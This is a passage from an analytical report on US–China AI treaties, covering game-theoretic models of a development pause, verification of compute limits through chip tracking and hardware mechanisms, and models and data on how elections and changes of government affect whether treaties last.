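Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than its gain from the agreement, which is R−P, or 1.5, so m can be at most 0.056. Monitoring at or below this limit can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

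| Case | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| The other country takes two months to resume development | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | never |
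| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | never |

Shared safety research makes a pause safer, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint. Cheating is then less tempting, and each side will pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36, after which too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If it costs twice as much, the agreement needs a longer window than the 12 months available at the start. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, so no affordable amount of monitoring at the original cost could deter it. American limits on chip sales to China may therefore make a pause easier to enforce, even though China resents them.

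These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the model, and no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. The results also depend on Gan's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the same simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

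Gan also ran the game with the risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. That danger makes a treaty attractive, but it also means the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to do so is not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

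The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. If compute grows during a pause, a country has less and less time to respond, even though the visible gap does not change. Under the same equations, a treaty that also froze the follower's compute would keep that time constant.

Two simplifications in Gan's model make an agreement look easier than it would be. The model counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out governments' fear of exposing secrets, which would lower the amount of monitoring that each side accepts. It also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that wanted to cut a cheater's chance of success from 68% to 10% would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times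 what the agreement is worth to it.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring chips known to inspectors, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

Counting declared chips is the simplest part of verification. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. These inspections would catch a country that moved declared chips to a secret site, but not one that hid chips it had never declared.

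Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at these companies and their suppliers could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier chips today.

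Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave roughly a million chips with no known owner, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building of that size. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found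 every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the operators of the test sites were not trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately concealed site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Whether this is good enough depends on the ceiling a treaty sets on training runs. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would pass 10^25 operations in about a month. They would need about eight years to reach 10^27, and 100,000 H100s would need nearly ten months. Of the four draft agreements that set such a ceiling, two put it at 10^25 or below and two at 10^27. A hidden site near the limit of detection could break a strict ceiling before anyone noticed, while a looser ceiling would leave more time to find the site. The ceiling would also have to fall over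 time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

A cheater could also spread its training run across many small sites. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre can still be used to break the rules, because the chips that run models for customers can also train new ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They designed the layers to be largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

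| Layer | What it could catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Code or models that differ from those declared | Basic versions are common; versions that resist a hostile state need new designs and perhaps new chips |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | They could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
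| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of some declared work | Chip time that the declared work does not account for | It needs tamper-proof equipment and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach, including hidden sites | Governments could start soon; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a cover story | Governments could start soon; results depend on how well staff can lie |
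| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Already in use for other treaties; its findings are hard for third parties to check |

If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of catching a cheater in time, there would be an 88% chance that at least one caught it. The last three layers are probably less independent than the others, because a state that can keep its staff silent weakens all three. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the first three until researchers solve a list of open problems, such as detecting code written to fool a partial re-run.

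*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Physical inspection, export controls and rough monitoring of electricity use are ready now. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a network of servers could be ready soon, and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Meters on the chip that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches all need more research. On-chip mechanisms might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty signed now could not rely on them, and in Gan's main example it would become unenforceable before they were in place.

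The verification methods that are ready now tend to reveal the most information. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as letting inspectors into data centres. But this access is what makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off severe, so a government that wants a verified treaty soon has to show its rival more than it would have to in a few years.

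Some proposals try to avoid this trade-off. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to answer users in text but not enough for the group to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

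A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a small processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip. It would monitor the chip's work and confirm that it followed the agreed rules, without revealing the model or the data. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to Ansari, the device's designers expect that protecting it fully against physical attack could take several years.

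Rivals would also have to trust the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that they design it together, or that each bloc supply its own processor for the device, which would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

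### The objection that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. They first argue that governments cannot count or cap AI as they do missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector taking inventory would see no difference. They say that countries compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that inspections and ceilings suit none of these.

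This argument is strong against limits on how countries use AI but weaker against limits on compute, because chips and power stations are physical objects and Epoch AI has traced most of the chips from outside. Model weights and engineers are much harder to count, and inspectors who visit data centres cannot verify a treaty that depends on counting them.

Their second argument, like McBride and Thierer's, is that China would cheat in order to catch up. On this view, Beijing wants a treaty because American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

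Verification researchers generally assume that the other side wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues look for methods that work against a state determined to hide a violation, and in Coe and Vaynman's model good enough monitoring removes the need for trust. The key factor is how much a country gains by breaking the agreement first.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates when breaking an agreement is worthwhile, using the same simple model that it applies to joining one. If winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the first country to do so has at least a 74% chance of winning, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74. If two countries are evenly matched and the other side detects cheating quickly and responds, each has a close to 50%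 chance of winning, so neither gains by cheating first. Slower detection gives the cheater a longer head start and raises its chance of winning.

The result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%, and even a modest head start could justify cheating. The model also assumes that conquest by a rival is as bad as a global catastrophe. A government that considers conquest much less bad has more reason to race than the model implies. A treaty that only monitors how chips are used would also let both sides keep them, so a single breach could set off a sudden race.

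Part of Dodge and Hochberg's second argument still holds. A whistleblower in China has far less protection than one in California, who can turn to courts, newspapers and rival employers. The three layers that governments could set up soonest would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China. A treaty that relied on them would be lopsided, which is a reason to develop the technical layers first.

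Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent, and to build AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on this supply chain for five to ten years. Denial does not require China's consent, but like a treaty it depends on knowing where chips go, which their own evidence shows is hard. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. If smuggling on this scale would ruin a treaty, it would also undermine export controls. A treaty could at least put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, which export controls cannot do.

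Dodge and Hochberg note that detecting a violation does not guarantee a response, since other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how governments would respond to a breach. Gan makes a response a condition of any deal, because monitoring deters cheating only if the country that discovers it would actually resume development.

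## Models of treaty-making under elections

A country can comply fully with an AI treaty and still lose it, because voters in the other country may elect a party that promised to leave. Monitoring does not help, since withdrawal is public and usually legal. The prospect of withdrawal affects what terms governments write, whether they sign, and whether they comply in the meantime.

### Turnover and the temptation to cheat

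If opponents of the treaty win half of US presidential elections and always withdraw after winning, the treaty has a 50% chance of surviving each election. With elections every four years, this is equivalent to a yearly survival rate of 0.5^(1/4), or about 84%, so the treaty has about a 16% chance of ending each year.

In the repeated game, restraint holds if δ, the weight a country puts on next year's payoff, is at least (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the payoff from racing alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing. A yearly chance h that the treaty will end even if both sides comply lowers this weight to δ(1−h). If T is 10, R is 3 and P is 1, restraint needs a weight of at least 0.78. A country with a δ of 0.9 meets this threshold, but if h is about 0.16, its weight falls to 0.76 and the treaty narrowly fails.

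Electoral turnover determines whether the treaty holds only when the temptation to break it is moderate. With the same R and P, a weight of 0.9 on future payoffs is enough to sustain restraint up to T = 21 if elections cannot end the treaty, but only up to about T = 9.2 if they can. A treaty survives elections if countries give up only a modest gain by complying, and it fails even without elections if breaking it would bring a decisive advantage.

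Elections in one country lead both to give less weight to a treaty's future gains. China has no comparable elections, but if a new American president can end the treaty, China's future gains from it are as uncertain as America's, so it has less reason to keep complying.

The yearly average slightly understates the risk to the treaty, because the risk is concentrated at elections, whose dates are known. Just after an election, the treaty is safe for four years. In the last year before the next election, half of its future value is at risk, and restraint holds only if T is below about 7.6. The treaty has to survive that year, because if both sides expect it to break down then, they have little reason to hold back the year before.

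Much depends on whether opponents keep the treaty once they are in power. If they win half of all elections but keep the treaty half the time, the weight rises to 0.84 and restraint holds at T = 10. New START, for example, outlasted Donald Trump's first administration, which neither extended nor withdrew from it.

### Why an incumbent may want a weak treaty

In this arithmetic, the treaty has fixed terms and the election is a coin toss. A real government negotiates the terms knowing that an election is coming, and the terms may help it win. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) modeled this for environmental agreements in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*. In their model, the home country's pollution harms a foreign country, and the two governments negotiate a treaty that requires the home country to cut its pollution or face a sanction. The home country then holds an election, and the winner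 decides whether to comply.

The two parties in the home country differ in how costly they find compliance, and the median voter, whose vote decides the election, is between them. A party complies if the sanction would cost it more than compliance. A treaty is strong if its sanction would make both parties comply, and weak if it would make only one comply. Suppose compliance costs the pro-treaty party 2, the median voter 4 and the anti-treaty party 6.

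| Sanction | Pro-treaty party | Anti-treaty party | Median voter's cost if the pro-treaty party wins | Median voter's cost if the anti-treaty party wins | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the sanction | Takes the sanction | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | Complies | Takes the sanction | 4 | 3 | Helps the anti-treaty party |
| 5 | Complies | Takes the sanction | 4 | 5 | Helps the pro-treaty party |
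| 7 | Complies | Complies | 4 | 4 | None |

With a sanction of 7, both parties would comply, so the treaty wins neither of them votes. With a sanction of 5, the median voter would rather comply than pay, which favors the pro-treaty party because only it would comply. With a sanction of 3, the median voter would rather pay, which favors the anti-treaty party because only it would pay. Each incumbent therefore has a reason to sign a weak treaty, but they prefer different sanctions. The best choice for a pro-treaty incumbent is about 6, the highest sanction its opponents would still pay rather than comply. For an anti-treaty incumbent, it is about 2.

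This manoeuvre creates a risk that the treaty will fail. Suppose that the incumbent would otherwise win half the time, and that each point of difference in the median voter's cost shifts its chances by five percentage points. A sanction of 6 then raises a pro-treaty incumbent's chance from 50% to 60%. If compliance is worth 10 to the foreign country, the two governments together gain 8 from it. If the incumbent loses, which has a 40% chance, they lose this gain and the home country suffers the sanction, so the expected loss is 0.4 × (8 + 6), or 5.6. The extra ten percentage points make up for this loss only if holding office is worth more than 56 to the incumbent. If compliance is worth 100 to the foreign country, office must be worth more than 416. The foreign country's benefit matters to the incumbent because the two governments can pay each other as part of the deal.

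Incumbents who value office below a certain threshold sign a strong treaty when their joint gain from compliance is positive, and no treaty when it is not. Incumbents who value office more always sign a weak treaty. Even an anti-treaty government will sign one when the costs of compliance exceed the benefits. Electoral ambition may therefore explain why governments sign weak treaties and why their successors abandon them. It cannot explain why frontier AI has no treaty, because in the model it makes governments more likely to sign one.

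A treaty can be weak in this sense without any sanctions. Subsidies for clean technology might lower everyone's cost of compliance by 5, leaving the pro-treaty party 3 better off from complying, the median voter 1 better off, and the anti-treaty party 1 worse off. The vote then divides as it does with a sanction of 5. Battaglini and Harstad also find that weak treaties contain excessive promises, because an incumbent who expects the other party to deliver only part of a promise makes it bigger to compensate.

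The main cases come from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases. American negotiators aimed to hold emissions at 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore took charge and accepted a 7% cut, which the Senate was very unlikely to approve. Gore expected climate policy to win votes in his 2000 presidential campaign. He lost to George W. Bush, who dropped the plan to ratify. In New Zealand, a conservative government negotiated the agreement, a Labour government ratified it in 2002, and in 2012 the conservatives, back in power, refused a second round of binding targets.

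The sequence of signing and abandonment is poor evidence of an electoral motive, because parties that simply disagreed about climate change would produce much the same history. Battaglini and Harstad cite better evidence from interviews with 26 American and European participants. The interviewers thought it likely that the Clinton administration had wanted an agreement that made it look climate-friendly.

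Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, reaches a different result by changing what happens after the election. In her model the winner decides whether to ratify, and if it refuses, both countries go back to setting their own emissions. A pro-environment incumbent therefore fears losing to a successor who would refuse to ratify, and if the parties are far apart, it often has to negotiate a less ambitious treaty. An incumbent who cares less about the environment doesn't face this risk, because its opponents would ratify almost any treaty it negotiated. On this logic, an AI treaty negotiated by a sceptical government would be modest but would have a good chance of surviving a change of government.

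### Signing before an election

New governments often reopen a treaty instead of withdrawing from it. In 1974 Britain's Labour government reopened the terms on which the Conservatives had joined the European Economic Community, and Trump later reopened the North American Free Trade Agreement. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, model a foreign government that offers concessions in return for a joint project. The home government accepts or refuses, an election follows, and whoever wins can try to renegotiate. Any deal the first government signed stays in force unless both sides agree to change it or the home government withdraws.

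Voters in this model face a dilemma. A hostile party, one that dislikes the project, can credibly threaten to quit and so extract better terms. But it may also quit when voters want to stay. The choice depends on how much the foreign government has left to concede. A voter prefers the hostile party if her own valuation of the project is below

(friendly party's valuation + hostile party's valuation)/2 + (foreign government's valuation − concession already agreed).

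Suppose the project is worth 3 to the foreign government, −1 to the friendly party and −2 to the hostile party. If the foreign government has offered no concession, every voter who values the project at less than 1.5 prefers the hostile party. If it has already conceded 2, only voters who value the project at less than −0.5 do. The concession therefore moves a voter who values the project at 0 from the hostile party to the friendly one, because that voter now has less to gain from a tough negotiator and more to lose if talks break down.

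A good deal therefore improves a friendly incumbent's chances of re-election and reduces a hostile one's. If the vote responds to the deal, a friendly government signs whenever the two governments gain jointly from the project now, and if an election is soon enough, it signs even when the project brings them a joint loss. A hostile government signs only if there is a joint gain and the election is not too soon. If it cares enough about office, even a fairly distant election will stop it from signing.

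If the deal cannot sway the vote, uncertainty about who will hold power next has no effect on whether the governments sign. The total they can expect to share after the election is the same with or without a first deal, and better terms for one side now come entirely at the expense of the other. The governments therefore sign exactly when the project benefits them jointly today.

This differs from the 16% calculation because the two models deal with different problems. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, nobody can cheat, because the foreign government pays only if the home government carries out the project. Nobody suffers lasting damage when a deal ends, either. Turnover harms agreements that rely on the prospect of future cooperation to deter cheating, because it shortens the future that governments take into account.

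*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that can demand a concession of 1/3 or 2/3 from the home country. A dovish leader would accept either, and a hawkish one would accept only 1/3. In the model, the deal made before an election determines the deal made after it, because a hawk who inherits a concession of 2/3 can credibly threaten to leave and get the concession reduced to zero.

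| Concession agreed before the election | Concession after a dove wins | Concession after a hawk wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Voters who look ahead prefer the hawk if there is no deal or a bad one, but have no reason to prefer her if there is a moderate deal, with a concession of 1/3. A hawk who badly wants re-election therefore refuses the moderate deal, which she would otherwise like, and may even sign the bad one and promise to reopen it. The dove wants the moderate deal because it takes away the hawk's advantage, so doves can end up with better terms than hawks.

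If the election is very near, the foreign power often prefers to wait and bargain with the winner. This gives a government like China's a reason to delay even if it does not oppose the treaty. Outside observers would see only a refusal and could mistake it for opposition.

Melnick and Smith illustrate their model with the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which Barack Obama's administration negotiated and Trump left in May 2018, promising a better one. No better agreement followed in his first term. The model assumes that the foreign power prefers any of the available deals to none, so a threat to walk away always works, but there was evidently a limit to what Iran would accept. Some evidence supports the broader idea that elections improve a government's bargaining position. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund demands milder labour-market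 reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. That research does not test Buisseret and Bernhardt's prediction that friendly and hostile governments behave differently.

### Ratification and bargaining power

In an older theory, the domestic constraint on negotiators comes from legislatures rather than voters. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator has to strike a bargain abroad that enough people at home will approve. The Schelling conjecture, named after the strategist Thomas Schelling, holds that a tough legislature can help a negotiator, who can refuse a demand by pointing out that it would never pass.

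*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) uses a simple example to show how a domestic constraint can improve a country's treaty terms but also raise the risk of no treaty. Suppose two equally strong countries must divide a burden of 10. Without domestic constraints, each takes 5. If the US Senate would reject any share above 4, the United States takes 4 and China takes 6, provided that China's leadership will accept 6. If the Chinese limit is 5, no division satisfies both countries and there is no treaty, even though both negotiators would have signed at 5 each.

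Elections can weaken or reverse the Schelling conjecture. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, an opposition party that grows more hostile may lose voters. If the party was unlikely to win anyway, and the deal strongly affects the vote, the foreign government worries less about having to deal with that party and offers the friendly government less. If the hostile party is a serious contender, its harder line still gets the friendly government better terms. Melnick and Smith find the Schelling effect even without a ratification vote. If voters are hawkish and judge leaders by what they have already delivered, a dovish leader rejects deals he would otherwise accept, just as he would if he needed a legislature's approval.

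Polarisation also makes approval harder, because the more reluctant party fears that its opponents will refuse to repeal a policy when its benefit falls. Harstad considers a policy that two parties must agree to adopt and must also agree to repeal, with a benefit that varies between 0 and 1 from one period to the next. If the parties put the policy's cost at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weight on the future is 0.9, the more reluctant party accepts the policy once its current benefit exceeds about 0.62. If they put the cost at 0.2 and 0.8, that party waits until the benefit reaches 0.96.

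A treaty that is hard to repeal is also a more credible promise to other countries. If withdrawal requires the consent of several parties at home, the one that finds compliance easiest can block it. The United States gains little credibility this way, because presidents have left treaties on their own authority. An implementing law would make its promises more credible, because only Congress can repeal it.

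### Punishing the leader

In several models, elections help countries cooperate. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, compare leaders who must seek re-election with leaders who stay in office forever. Both play a prisoner's dilemma on behalf of countries that last indefinitely. Cooperation is easier to sustain between leaders who must seek re-election, because the prospect of losing office disciplines them.

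The discipline works only on leaders who can run again. In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, an earlier version of the work, Conconi and Sahuguet find that full cooperation is impossible without the chance of re-election. On this view, an American president in a second term is a poor treaty partner unless he cares a great deal about his party's prospects. But if voters give heavy weight to recent performance, leaders in different countries collude to get each other re-elected, and term limits may help cooperation.

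How voters might enforce a treaty is clearest in the work of McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*. When a leader cheats, the other country refuses to cooperate with that leader but resumes cooperation with a successor. Voters can restore the benefits of the agreement by replacing the leader. They do so if the cost of replacement is no more than (R−P)δ/(1−δ), which is 18 with R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. A leader who expects this and who values each year in office at V keeps the agreement if

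δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−R+V).

With T = 10 and V = 10, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.41, well below even the turnover-adjusted weight of 0.76. The leader's threshold is lower than the country's whenever V exceeds R−P, meaning that the leader values a year in office more than the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. This is probably true of most politicians. Voters may even want the leader to cheat and collect the gain, and then vote the leader out anyway to repair relations.

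A change of leader can also help restore cooperation after it breaks down. McGillivray and Smith's example is Jordan, whose Gulf neighbours cut economic ties because it would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died eight years later, the neighbours offered his son money and trade almost at once, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* later modelled leader-specific punishment when governments cannot observe each other's conduct perfectly. In this model, leaders whom voters can easily replace can still commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation than leaders who are hard to remove.

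In McGillivray and Smith's model, accountability would help the United States and China cooperate only if both leaders were accountable. If either is hard to remove, the threshold for cooperation returns to (T−R)/(T−P), which is 0.78 in the example. Replacing a Chinese leader would probably take far more than the public would be willing to do to restore an AI treaty. American voters' ability to discipline their own president would therefore not make the two countries any more able to cooperate.

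The model also assumes that all citizens value the agreement equally and that the leader cheats. But an elected successor who openly withdraws, after promising to during the campaign, is doing what the winning voters asked for, so they have no reason to punish the withdrawal.

Political instability may also encourage governments to sign treaties, because a government that expects to lose office can use one to constrain its successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, find that more countries join when politics is unstable and polarised, especially if the effects on other countries are small. Frontier AI has large effects on other countries, so the finding supports this argument less well for an AI treaty than for, say, an agreement on mostly domestic pollution.

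### Applying the models to AI

Buisseret and Bernhardt's model suits the United States and China fairly well because only one side faces elections, a simplification they want to remove in later work. It would be much less suitable for a treaty among several democracies. Their electoral results and Battaglini and Harstad's weak-treaty result also require voters to care about the treaty. If Americans choose presidents on other grounds, an incumbent gains nothing by weakening the text, and the only remaining effect comes from the chance that the incumbent will be replaced.

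Battaglini and Harstad's (2020) findings on sanctions need more adjustment before they can be applied to AI treaties. They present the findings as applying to international treaties in general, but their cases are environmental, and they note that trade and arms-control agreements usually specify enforcement in more detail. Their model also assumes that the foreign country will certainly impose the agreed sanction. Under New START, by contrast, the other side could do little about a breach except stop complying too.

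An AI treaty would probably work the same way, with a return to racing as the sanction. Negotiators cannot set the size of this sanction, because it depends on how bad each party thinks racing is. The penalty looks heavy to a party that thinks mutual racing is dangerous, but a party that shares McBride and Thierer's view, that the United States would lose more from limits than from competition, sees no penalty. A treaty that relied on this threat would be weak even if nobody intended it to be. Adding a penalty outside AI, such as a loss of trade access, could make the treaty stronger, because a party would suffer it whatever it believed about AI.

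The models assume that a broken deal leaves no lasting damage, which is the assumption that fits AI worst. A country that pauses AI development while its rival prepares to leave the treaty may not be able to catch up. In the four-year example, suppose the successor government leaves without warning and races alone for a year. If the abandoned country gets 0 in that year, the highest payoff from cheating at which it will still restrain itself falls only from 9.2 to 8.6. If being left behind means subjugation and it gets −10, the figure falls to about 2.7. That is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it would do better to cheat first, however small the gain.

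A withdrawal clause can prevent most of this loss if the notice period is longer than the time the other country needs to restart its own development. New START's three-month notice period might have been enough for missiles, which take years to build. For AI, the right length depends on how quickly a country can reassemble its researchers and return its chips to training, and on whether inspectors stay in place until the notice runs out.

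## Treaty records and surveys on changes of government

Elections would give a treaty a 16% chance of ending each year only if the White House often changed party and the new party usually withdrew from the treaty. The White House changed party at six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024, but the new party has usually stayed in treaties, with some prominent agreements as exceptions.

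### Alliances and new leaders

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They focused on cases where a new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the old one, since a successor with the same backers has little reason to change course. After such a change, non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date, but the change had no effect in democracies.

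This finding is close to the reverse of the usual worry about a treaty between the United States and China, which is that American voters will make the United States the unreliable partner. But it concerns changes in the ruling coalition, and China has had few of these, since every leader since 1949 has come from the Communist Party. An autocracy that drops its commitments whenever its ruling group changes can still be a steady partner for decades if that group stays in power.

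Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade, using data from 1918 to 2018. Democracies were steadier than non-democracies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. They argue that democratic elections give leaders less incentive to change course, and that the rules for making policy give them less opportunity. A candidate who needs centrist votes gains little by abandoning an agreement that centrists like, and a winner who wants to abandon it anyway may need other people's consent. The point about consent fits American treaties poorly, because presidents have withdrawn from them without asking the Senate.

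Trade is the exception in their results, because a new leader with different supporters tended to change trade policy in democracies too. Most voters never notice an alliance in peacetime, but a tariff moves jobs and profits from one group to another, so parties take sides on it. A cap on data centres would be more like a tariff, since it would hurt chip makers, cloud companies and construction firms and please people who fear for their jobs or live next to a planned site. If the parties divided along those lines, the trade results would be a better guide to an AI treaty than the alliance results.

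Alliances are also easier to keep than limits on a technology. An alliance requires little until there is a war, whereas a limit on AI would constantly hold back new products and economic growth. Allies usually want each other to be strong, and rivals do not. A country whose ally leaves loses a promise of help and can look for another ally, but a country that complied with an AI treaty may be behind if its rival leaves. The alliance data suggest that new governments in democracies don't drop commitments merely because their predecessors made them, but the data cannot show how a new government would treat a commitment that hurts its own supporters.

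The measure also records only early termination, so an agreement that a new government allows to expire counts as kept. New START would count as kept, although it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### How long American agreements last

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tracked 7,966 American agreements that the State Department listed as in force between 1982 and 2012, checking each year which had dropped off the list. About 5% were treaties approved by the Senate, and the rest were executive agreements. One in five agreements ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average.

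Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's support in the Senate. To illustrate the gap, he combined the most common value of each characteristic, which produced a hypothetical defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan. He estimates that this agreement would have a 50% chance of breaking down within the period as an executive agreement, and a 15% chance as a treaty. The 15% estimate is less certain because only 1% of the defence agreements in his data are treaties, so it depends heavily on how treaties fared in other fields, such as extradition, where they make up 94% of agreements.

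Spread evenly over 30 years, those chances come to about 2.3% a year for the executive agreement and 0.5% for the treaty. In the repeated game with a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and a weight of 0.9 on the next year, they barely matter:

| Why the agreement might end | Chance of ending each year | Highest payoff from cheating (T) at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 0% | 21 |
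| Nyarko's example, as a treaty | 0.5% | 20 |
| Nyarko's example, as an executive agreement | 2.3% | 18 |
| Opponents win half of elections and always leave | 16% | 9.2 |
| Opponents win two thirds of elections and always leave | 24% | 7.3 |

Elections would be a minor obstacle to an AI agreement if it were as durable as the average American agreement, but it may not be. Most of the agreements in Nyarko's data deal with matters that candidates don't campaign on, such as stolen vehicles, and the data stop before Donald Trump's first election. An AI treaty between the United States and China would attract far more attention.

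Nyarko thinks treaties last longer than executive agreements because they take more political effort. A president who works to win two thirds of the Senate signals a serious commitment. His evidence for this is thin, as he acknowledges. Treaties ended at about 27% of the rate of executive agreements when the president had weak support in the Senate, and at about 31% when support was stronger. The signal also comes from the president who signs, while the danger to an AI treaty comes from the next one. After an election, the Senate vote would protect the treaty mainly by showing that senators from both parties supported it.

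Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long each agreement was supposed to last. Governments design most international agreements to end, but in his data one that expires on schedule looks the same as one that broke down. START I, for example, dropped off the State Department's list after it expired as planned and New START replaced it. Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the UN's treaty collection, 76 of which involved the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with matters whose future benefits and drawbacks were hard to predict.

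Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a commitment credible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to raise and steady coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing quickly, wanted room to expand. They could not have agreed on permanent shares, but they could accept shares that lasted a few years. Governments revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time. By contrast, the convention against racial discrimination has no end date and, she argues, requires much less of its members.

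In some ways, the coffee agreement is closer to an AI treaty than an alliance is. It restricted the sale of something valuable, divided the restriction between established and rising producers, and relied on importing countries to enforce it. But it also brought producers higher prices in return, and a cap on AI would have no such built-in reward.

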